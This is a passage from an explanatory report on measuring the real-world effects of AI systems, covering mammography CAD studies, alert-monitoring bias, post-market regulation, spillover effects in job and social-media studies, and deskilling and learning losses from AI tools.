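A 2007 study examined mammography at 43 facilities in three states, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. But radiologists were still learning to use the software and mostly reading film, and only 156 women with cancer had been screened with it, too few to rule out a modest gain in sensitivity.

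*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) answered most of these objections with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With the software they found slightly more in-situ cancers, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed, but no more invasive ones. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change these results.

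Women and clinics with the software might have differed from those without it, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible tumour when the software hasn't marked it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, but the result doesn't suggest a benefit.

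The software did not perform as well in clinical use as in the laboratory, partly because of false alarms. Even on the most optimistic estimate, it would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss thousands of false marks may well dismiss the useful one too.

A European randomised trial of 31,057 women, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it. American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, so they needed a comparison of one reader with and without the software, and nobody had run a randomised trial of that.

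By 2015 the software was costing more than $400 million a year. In a commentary in The Hospitalist, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it. Modern AI is a different technology, and the Swedish trial found more cancers with it, so it won't necessarily fail as the older software did. But the same sequence could easily happen again. Clinics were paid for using the software regardless of results, and each new adopter left fewer clinics to compare with. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, 83% of mammograms were digital and read with the software by 2012, so a study starting then would have had few mammograms read without it.

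### When a working alert looks worse

Hospitals often monitor an alert by checking whether its predictions still come true. This can mislead them, because staff act on the alert to prevent what it predicts. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, prompt treatment prevents a third of the deteriorations among those the alert flags.

| | Alert running silently | Staff respond to alert |
|---|---|---|
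| **Patients flagged** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Flagged patients who deteriorate** | 300 | 200 |
| **Other patients who deteriorate** | 100 | 100 |
| **Share of flagged patients who deteriorate** | 30% | 20% |
| **Share of deteriorations flagged** | 75% | 67% |
| **All deteriorations** | 400 | 300 |

Both measures of the software's accuracy fall, even though the software is as good as before and 100 fewer patients deteriorate. Its alerts would all look false if staff rescued every flagged patient, but would keep their original measured accuracy if everyone ignored them.

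Retraining can turn this measurement problem into harm to patients. Suppose patients with very low blood pressure tend to do well in the hospital's recent records because staff rushed to treat them. A model retrained on those records may learn that low blood pressure isn't very dangerous and stop flagging these patients, who then stop getting prompt treatment.

The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. According to The Hospitalist, the Epic index predicts a combined outcome that includes calls to the rapid response team. In New Jersey, a high score triggers a message to that team. If staff record the resulting visit as a call, the alert has caused the outcome the index predicted, and the index will seem more accurate whether or not the patient was in danger.

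The bottom row of the table is a better guide than the accuracy figures, provided the hospital can estimate how many patients would have deteriorated without the alert. The hospital can also withhold a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. That gives an unbiased measure of accuracy, and it is easier to defend early on, when nobody knows whether the alerts save lives. It is hard to justify once the hospital has good evidence that they do.

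### What regulators require after release

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that covers many AI medical devices, to run a post-market monitoring system. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. In the meantime, the EU's medical device law imposes similar duties.

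In the United States, device makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but it doesn't generally require makers of AI devices to measure what happens to patients. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in real use, but this created no new requirements. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software, leaving more of that software outside its oversight.

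Incident reporting works for failures that someone can trace, such as a tenfold dosing error, and it finds them faster than any statistical comparison would. But the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident only once it has established that its system caused the harm, or was reasonably likely to have caused it. When harm is spread across many patients, nobody establishes either for any individual patient.

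Suppose a faulty alert raised the death rate among high-risk patients from 18.6% to 19.6%. Of every 10,000 such patients, nearly 2,000 would die, 100 of them because of the alert, and the regulator might never receive a report. A comparison of about 25,000 patients with the alert and 25,000 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if we use the rule of thumb from the Kenyan trial and ignore clustering.

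Monitoring performance doesn't fill this gap if it only tracks accuracy, since accuracy can fall when an alert works and hold steady when staff ignore it. A more useful rule would require hospitals to record when and in which departments they switched on each system, which version they used, and which patients' care involved it. Researchers could link that log to death records and cancer registries years later. Neither the veterans' study nor the comparison of two eras had a record of which colonoscopies used AI, though keeping one would have taken little effort.

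## Effects on people who never used the system

An ordinary randomised trial uses the people without the system to estimate what would have happened to the people with it if they had gone without it. This works only if the system has no effect on the people who don't have it. Statisticians call the assumption that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome *no interference*. The notation used so far assumes this, because Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) give each person only two possible outcomes. If a person's outcome also depends on who else has the system, that person has a possible outcome for every way of handing it out, which for 20 people is 2²⁰, or about a million.

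The assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome is reasonable for blood pressure pills, but it fails for vaccines, because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. It also fails for AI whenever people share or compete for something. A triage program that moves one patient up the queue moves others down. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that when algorithms build feeds from collective behaviour, one person's activity can change what other people see. These effects go beyond contamination between clinicians, because they reach people who receive no part of the intervention being tested.

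### A thousand applicants for a hundred jobs

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance of being hired. Researchers randomly give half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Employers then hire 60 of the 500 users (12%) and 40 of the 500 non-users (8%).

The trial was properly randomised, and its gain of 4 percentage points was calculated correctly. But giving the tool to all 1,000 applicants would not raise the overall hiring rate, because there would still be only 100 jobs. Half of the measured gain is a real improvement in the users' hiring rate, from 10% to 12%, and the other half is a fall in the non-users' rate, from 10% to 8%.

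The table extends the example to other levels of adoption, assuming a user is always 1.5 times as likely as a non-user to get a job.

| Share with the tool | Users hired | Non-users hired | Gain a trial would show | All applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | – | 10% | – | 10% |
| **10%** | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8 points | 10% |
| **50%** | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 10% |
| **90%** | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.4 points | 10% |
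| **100%** | 10% | – | – | 10% |

A smaller trial overstates the benefit of giving everyone the tool even more. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants have it, the others still have a 9.95% chance of success, so they are an almost perfect comparison group. But the measured gain is then 5 points, while the gain would be zero if all 1,000 had the tool. The trial correctly measures what one applicant gains when hardly anyone else has the tool, which is useful to that applicant but misleading to a government considering whether to pay for everyone to have it.

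The table also shows why people might buy such a tool even if it doesn't help them as a group. When 90% of applicants have it, an applicant loses 3.4 points by going without it.

The fixed number of jobs is a strong assumption. Better applications might help employers fill vacancies that would otherwise stay open, so some of the gain would remain even if every applicant used the tool. Or employers might learn less from applications that all read equally well, and make worse choices. Comparing users with non-users in the same market can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show what happens in a market without the tool.

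### Direct, spillover and total effects

Hudgens and Halloran defined the separate effects in 2008, in work that became standard in vaccine research. Write Ȳ(1; α) for the average outcome of people who have the system when a share α of their group has it, and Ȳ(0; α) for the average outcome of people in the same group who don't. Here are their four effects, with values for the job market in which half the applicants have the tool:

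- The *direct effect* is Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α), the difference between users and non-users in the same group: 12 − 8 = 4 points.
- The *spillover effect* is Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; 0), the change for non-users because others have the system: 8 − 10 = −2 points.
- The *total effect* is Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; 0), the difference between being a user and living where nobody has the system: 12 − 10 = 2 points.
- The *overall effect* is the change in the average for everyone, users and non-users together: 10 − 10 = 0.

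The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects (4 − 2 = 2). *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* gives the same formulas with the signs reversed, because vaccine researchers count infections prevented. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes that when nobody affects anybody else, the spillover effect is zero and the direct and total effects are equal. Researchers running ordinary trials can then ignore the distinction.

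All these effects depend on α. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes the overall effect as the one of obvious interest to decision-makers, because it gives them a single number. But that number holds only for a particular way of handing out the system. At full adoption everyone is a user, so the total and overall effects are the same. A government that plans to give the system to everyone needs this figure, which is zero in the example.

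Spillovers can also be positive. A trial that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people in one town would understate the vaccine's benefit, because the unvaccinated would catch fewer infections too. Researchers hope the AI-enabled stethoscope will reduce antibiotic resistance, which would be a spillover of this kind.

The definitions assume that only the share of people who use the system matters, not which people use it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that without such an assumption there are too many possible spillovers to estimate any of them well. The assumption is probably good enough for a large job market. It is less convincing for chatbots, since a teenager may notice far more when a best friend starts confiding in one than when classmates do.

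Spillovers are easy to miss because they are often spread thinly across many people. If half the applicants have the tool and one more person gets it, that person's chance of a job rises by 4 percentage points, and the other 999 applicants' chances fall by a total of 4 points, or about 0.004 points each. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) proves more generally that the average direct effect and a matching indirect effect add up to the effect of a policy change.

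### Randomising markets and varying the share treated

The simplest remedy is to randomise whole markets or communities. If everyone in some cities gets the tool and nobody in other cities does, the difference between the cities' average outcomes is the effect of full adoption. Any losses that non-users suffer when only some people in a city have the tool no longer distort the comparison.

Comparing groups can measure effects on people who never used the system only if those effects stay inside each group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption partial interference. For example, a tool that helps applicants in Lyon get jobs in Paris would spoil a comparison of the two cities, because it could also affect applicants in Paris.

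Researchers also have to measure everyone in the group. GOLDEN BRIDGE II randomised Chinese hospitals but enrolled only people with strokes. If the software led neurologists to spend more time on those patients and less on others, the results would not have shown any harm to the others. The Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts randomised individual patients who shared doctors and hospitals. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. If beds were scarce, patients in the comparison group may have received less as a result, which would make the alerts look better than they were. Nothing suggests this happened, but the trial's design could not have revealed it.

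Randomising whole markets gives the effect of full adoption without showing who gains and who loses along the way. A *two-stage randomised trial* can show both. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) sets out the steps. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%. They then randomly choose that share of people within each group. The results allow several comparisons:

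| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| **Treated and untreated people in the same areas** | Direct |
| **Untreated people in treated areas, and people in areas with no treatment** | Spillover |
| **Treated people, and people in areas with no treatment** | Total |
| **Everyone in treated areas, and everyone in areas with no treatment** | Overall |

The areas with no treatment are essential, since three of the four comparisons use them.

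Detecting spillovers also takes larger samples than detecting direct effects. In the job example, by the rule of thumb from the Kenyan trial, detecting the direct effect of 4 points takes about 900 applicants per group, while detecting the spillover of 2 points takes about 3,300. The spillover comparison is also between markets, so the sample size must account for clustering. With 500 people from each market and an intracluster correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 6, which raises the requirement to about 20,000 people per group, or 40 markets with the tool and 40 without.

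### Job counselling in 235 French labour markets

The best-known trial of this kind tested human advice rather than AI. In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had spent at least six months without finding stable work. A caseworker was supposed to meet each job-seeker weekly and look for suitable vacancies. The agencies could earn up to €2,100 per person, but three-quarters of that depended on the person finding a job lasting at least six months and then keeping it.

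In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer a programme for job-seekers to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those eligible, then randomly chose who would receive the offer within each market. Nearly 30,000 people took part, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes.

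After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. The total effect on people offered counselling was therefore only about 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 points. In an ordinary trial, which would have compared only people in the same areas, the programme would have looked like a success. The 2.5-point advantage had also disappeared after 12 months.

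About 35% of the people offered counselling enrolled. The other 65% presumably faced the same tougher competition as everyone else. If they also lost 2.1 points, those who enrolled must have gained about 5 points for the average across everyone with an offer to be 0.4. So the counselling may have helped the people who took it up quite a lot, at the expense of others, including some who had turned it down.

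The same figures suggest that the average job-seeker did slightly worse in areas with the programme. If half the people in an area gained 0.4 points and the other half lost 2.1, the average effect was −0.85 points. The data are much too noisy to establish net harm, but Crépon and colleagues conclude that the number of jobs the programme created was negligible compared with its cost.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than the clean design might suggest. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level. For a narrower outcome, fixed-term contracts of more than six months, the loss was 1.3 points and not significant. Displacement should also leave people without counselling worse off where more of their competitors had it, but the researchers could not detect any difference between areas with different shares of counselled people. They suggest that the trial may have been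 too small to detect one.

The losses were larger in weak labour markets and where eligible graduates competed mainly with each other, as one would expect from displacement. In the most competitive markets, people without counselling were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than people in similar markets with no programme. This pattern makes displacement more believable, although subgroup results are less reliable than the main result.

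Economists disagree about how much displacement to expect. In standard models of job search, employers respond to more active job-seekers by creating more vacancies, so nobody loses out. Crépon and colleagues use a model in which each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the last, so firms don't create enough jobs to absorb the extra effort. An earlier study of a British programme for unemployed young people found no significant spillovers, while one in Denmark found hints of substantial harm to people outside the programme. Neither study randomised how many people took part in each area, a problem the French experiment solved.

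Even the French trial couldn't measure every spillover, because it followed only eligible graduates. A less educated applicant who missed out on a job because it went to a graduate with a caseworker would not appear in the data. An employment agency that wanted to give job-seekers an AI application tool could copy the design almost unchanged, but should follow everyone looking for work in the area. The trial would have to start before most applicants had a similar tool.

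### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Some products, such as social networks, are hard to test one person at a time because their effects depend on whether other people use them. Several trials have paid people to use social media less for one to 12 weeks, and found that their wellbeing improved. But these trials measure the effect of using a network less while everyone else stays on it, which may differ from the effect of introducing the network.

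The two effects could even have opposite signs. Suppose students at a college score 50 on a wellbeing scale before a network arrives. Once most of them have joined, users score 47 and non-users score 45, because classmates now organise parties on the network and non-users don't hear about them. If a trial persuaded a few students to leave, their scores would fall by 2 points. The network would seem good for students, although both groups were better off before it existed. In the notation above, the direct effect is +2, the spillover effect is −5 and the total effect is −3.

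In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) estimated how Facebook's arrival affected whole colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other US colleges in stages, admitting only students with a college email address. It opened to the general public in September 2006. The researchers combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. In a difference-in-differences analysis, they compared changes in responses at colleges that gained access with changes over the same period at colleges whose access had not changed.

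Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to about 27%.

The survey did not ask whether students used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at the college, including the roughly 15% without an account. This helps in measuring Facebook's effect on the college as a whole, but Braghieri and colleagues can't separate the direct effect from the spillover.

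If the whole effect had fallen on students without accounts, each of them would have had to experience an effect of 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. If it had fallen only on students with accounts, 0.10 would have been enough. The effect on severe depression (0.07 standard deviations) was also close to the effect on feeling depressed in one of the trials that paid people to leave Facebook (0.09). This suggests that most of the harm came from people's own use, and that the individual trial would have missed little of it. But the two studies took place more than a decade apart and with different people, so the similarity might be a coincidence.

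Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The method allows for different starting levels, and Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health was trending differently across the colleges before the launch. The effect grew during the first semesters of access, although the usual regression, which includes earlier adopters in the comparison group, did not show this growth.

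Facebook in 2005 lacked many of its current features, so the study is weak evidence about today's social media. Its design would suit AI companions and chatbots if they were released in the same way, but ChatGPT opened to most of the world on one day in November 2022. Buying university students a chatbot licence today changes their exposure much less than Facebook's arrival did, because most of them can already use a chatbot at home.

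### What employment gaps can and can't show

Current research on AI and jobs has the same problem as the trial of the application tool. Researchers compare people whose work is more exposed to AI with people whose work is less exposed, but both groups are in the same labour market.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since August 2025, mainly because employers were hiring fewer young people rather than because more were leaving. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

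The researchers call these findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the number of jobs lost would still be unknown. Suppose that without AI there would be 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in less exposed ones. Each row of this table produces a 19% gap.

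| What AI does | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removes jobs only in exposed occupations** | 810 | 1,000 | 190 fewer |
| **Moves workers from exposed to less exposed occupations** | 895 | 1,105 | None |
| **Reduces jobs in both** | 729 | 900 | 371 fewer |
| **Creates jobs only in less exposed occupations** | 1,000 | 1,235 | 235 more |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. A graduate who would have become a programmer and instead becomes an electrician lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. The comparison counts that person twice, although nobody is out of work. (The graduate may still be worse off, for instance if the new job pays less.)

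The lack of widespread displacement makes the worst scenarios less likely, but total employment could be growing and still be lower than it would have been without AI.

France has a similar gap in hiring. *Generative AI* (October 2026), written for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since the end of 2022 firms there have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

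Some of the press coverage turned this into an absolute loss. Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) states in its headline that AI has destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year in France. Counting destroyed contracts requires knowing how many young people firms would have hired without AI. Hiring in less exposed occupations can show this only if AI left it unchanged. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) cites a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs under a headline about AI replacing remote workers. But firms can hire fewer people without replacing existing staff. A firm of 100 people that used to hire ten and lose ten each year still has 100 people if it now hires eight and loses eight. The loss falls on the two people who would have been hired, though they may have found work elsewhere.

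Comparing firms has the same weakness as comparing occupations. If firms that use AI win customers from firms that don't, the AI users may keep their staff while their competitors shrink. If the AI users instead turn away applicants whom their competitors then hire, the competitors will employ more people than they would have without AI. Finding no difference between the two kinds of firm therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect on total employment.

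Unemployment figures partly avoid the problem of people moving between occupations, because someone who finds a different job is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change either result.

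Fairlie and Wu's results could fit with the American payroll data if many young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other ones, if the payroll data exaggerate the gap, or if the effect is still too small to show up in a survey. Two of Fairlie and Wu's three comparisons are also relative. If AI made finding work harder by the same amount for recent graduates and older ones, the difference between them would stay the same.

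A two-stage trial could in principle measure the effect on everyone, but no government can withhold AI from half its cities, and remote work would spread the effects across any boundary. Comparing regions that adopt AI quickly with regions that adopt it slowly would include people who change occupation within a region, but it would miss any effect AI has on the whole country. Economists can estimate those national effects only with a model of how jobs, wages and demand affect each other, and their estimates will depend heavily on the model.

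### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research to describe these effects. *Personal exposure* is a person's own deliberate use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. *Ambient exposure* is the AI in a person's surroundings, including the algorithms that rank news, triage patients in emergency departments and assess insurance claims. One person's use can add to other people's ambient exposure, much as one person's driving adds to the pollution others breathe.

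Someone who has never opened a chatbot can still be exposed to AI, which is a problem for any study that uses non-users as its comparison group. If AI triage made emergency care safer for everyone in a city, comparing the city's chatbot users with its non-users would not detect the benefit, because both groups would receive it.

Non-users also tend to have less education than users. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of people with at least a bachelor's degree. Education is closely linked to health, so users would probably be healthier even if AI had no effect on their health. AI companies' usage records can't be used to compare the two groups because they contain only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these records to studying smoking with data only from people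 who buy cigarettes. They also say that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

One proposed study would start to fill this gap for one personal exposure, long-term chatbot use among teenagers. Researchers would follow people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression for 12 months, tracking their chatbot use through their own reports and phone logs. The outcome would be a new episode of depression, defined as either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard questionnaire for adolescents. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and relationships with peers.

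If 10% of light users and 12% of heavy users became depressed, the study would need only about 3,900 teenagers in each group to detect the difference. The harder problem, which Parikh and colleagues acknowledge, is that teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support. Heavy users would then have more depression even if the chatbots were helping them. Excluding people with a previous diagnosis only partly solves this, because many depressed teenagers have never seen a doctor about it. Researchers should also give everyone the questionnaire at the start and exclude those who already score above the threshold.

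The study as outlined would also miss most spillovers. If a boy's friends talk to chatbots instead of to him, he may become lonelier without using one himself. He would count as a light user, and his loneliness would make heavy use look less harmful. The researchers could look for this effect fairly cheaply by recruiting whole year groups from many schools and recording what share of each year group uses chatbots heavily. Comparing light users across schools would give a rough estimate of the spillover. This estimate would be less trustworthy than the French trial's, because schools with many heavy users probably differ in other ways.

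Ambient exposure needs other methods. Parikh and colleagues suggest studying sudden changes, such as a platform altering its safety filters or a country passing a law on AI. This approach is promising, but when a change reaches everyone on the same day, researchers can compare later outcomes only with earlier ones, so the study has all the weaknesses of a before-and-after design. Where laws differ between countries, one country could serve as a comparison for another, as long as health in both was following similar trends beforehand.

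The comparison with pollution has limits, several of which Parikh and colleagues discuss. More soot is worse for people, whereas AI can help or harm, and moderate use might be good for someone whom heavy use would hurt. A study that assumed harm rises steadily with use could miss both the benefit of moderate use and the harm of heavy use. Treating AI as a pollutant also risks making ordinary use sound like a disease. Chosen and unchosen exposure can also overlap, as when a person decides to scroll through health videos but an algorithm selects which ones appear.

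Comparing places is much less useful for studying AI than for studying pollution. Epidemiologists can compare a smoky city with a clean one, but one update to a model can change what millions of people see wherever they live.

The most serious difference may be that exposure to a chatbot is harder to measure than exposure to soot. A monitor can record how much soot is in the air, and a microgram is much the same for everyone who breathes it. But a chatbot adapts to what each person types, so an hour of use is different for every user. One teenager may spend the hour practising French and another describing suicidal thoughts, yet a study that records only time would treat their exposure as the same.

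## When the users, the system and the comparison group change

A trial's result is easiest to use when both the treatment and the control stay the same. A *stable treatment* means that the software and the way people use it are the same at the end of the study as at the start. A *stable control* means that going without the system is still the same as it was before anyone had it. Blood pressure pills come close to meeting both conditions, since a pill's chemistry doesn't change and patients don't get better or worse at taking it.

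During a study of an AI deployment, doctors and pupils often gain or lose skills as they use the AI, developers replace the software every few months, and people in the comparison group start using AI tools of their own. Measuring delayed effects requires a longer study, which gives all these changes more time to happen.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Software that points out polyps could teach doctors what to look for, or it could make them less attentive when it is off. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100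 examinations following its introduction.

Doctors working unaided found adenomas in 28.4% of people (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they weren't beginners.

However, this is a before-and-after study, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the middle of it, on January 1, 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with the software, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that the fall remained after adjustment for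 age, sex and alarm symptoms. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find.

Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male ones, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it isn't clear that the growths they missed were dangerous.

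A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023, with the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. The same doctors, 53 according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), worked with and without it. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others neither improved nor got worse.

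An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That seems too strong. The editorial notes that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and had developers of the software on its team. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the software. The patient groups were also imperfectly matched. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without the software and 16 in the group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged two centimetres across and doctors were unlikely to need the software to spot them.

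In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) withdrew the AI software after doctors had been using it. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the study measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
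|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The final phase came about ten months after the first for the experienced doctors and 17 months after for the others. Neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. For the experienced doctors the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a fall of about five percentage points is still possible. For the less experienced doctors, most of the apparent rise disappears after adjusting for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03).

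Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But this can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between rooms with and without the software for three years. On the evidence so far, a six-point drop within three months is probably not typical. A drop of one or two points could have been too small for any of the three studies to detect.

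Even a real loss of skill doesn't always matter. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. The loss matters if the software will sometimes be unavailable, or if people need the skill to notice when the software is wrong. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the need to supervise AI, and cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. For colonoscopy, the best outcome would be for doctors to benefit from the software without depending on it, and the Norwegian results suggest that this is possible.

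### Practice with AI and exams without it

Using AI can cause experienced doctors to lose a skill, and it may keep pupils from ever learning one. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand high school pupils practise maths with one of two GPT-4 chatbots or with neither. "GPT Base" behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, while "GPT Tutor" had instructions designed to protect learning.

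Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. Then the pupils took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had a chatbot, whereas the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm. The exam followed the practice in the same session, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted until the end of the year.

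A school that looked only at the practice grades would have judged both chatbots a great success. It would have mistaken performance with AI for a lasting ability, an error that Mondal and Bhardwaj call "temporal collapse".

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

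Much of that gap may be an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test without knowing any maths. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, which left the comparison group with stronger participants. A second experiment, which analysed 585 people, instead used a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant.

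So a small loss in unaided performance looks real, but the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have differed in motivation from those who asked for hints. The participants also had no reason to care about fractions, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Pupils with an exam coming up might try harder once the chatbot was gone.

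A third study, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found that AI helped undergraduates learn. The students studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

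A plausible reason the results differ is that the AI replaced different activities. In the maths studies, students built skill by solving problems, so a chatbot that solved the problems for them took away that practice. In the essay study, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which may be a better way to learn about a new topic. All three studies suggest that getting help has different effects from getting answers. None of them followed anyone for longer than a week, which is too short to show what a pupil will know after years of schooling with a chatbot.

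### A month of chatbots and wellbeing

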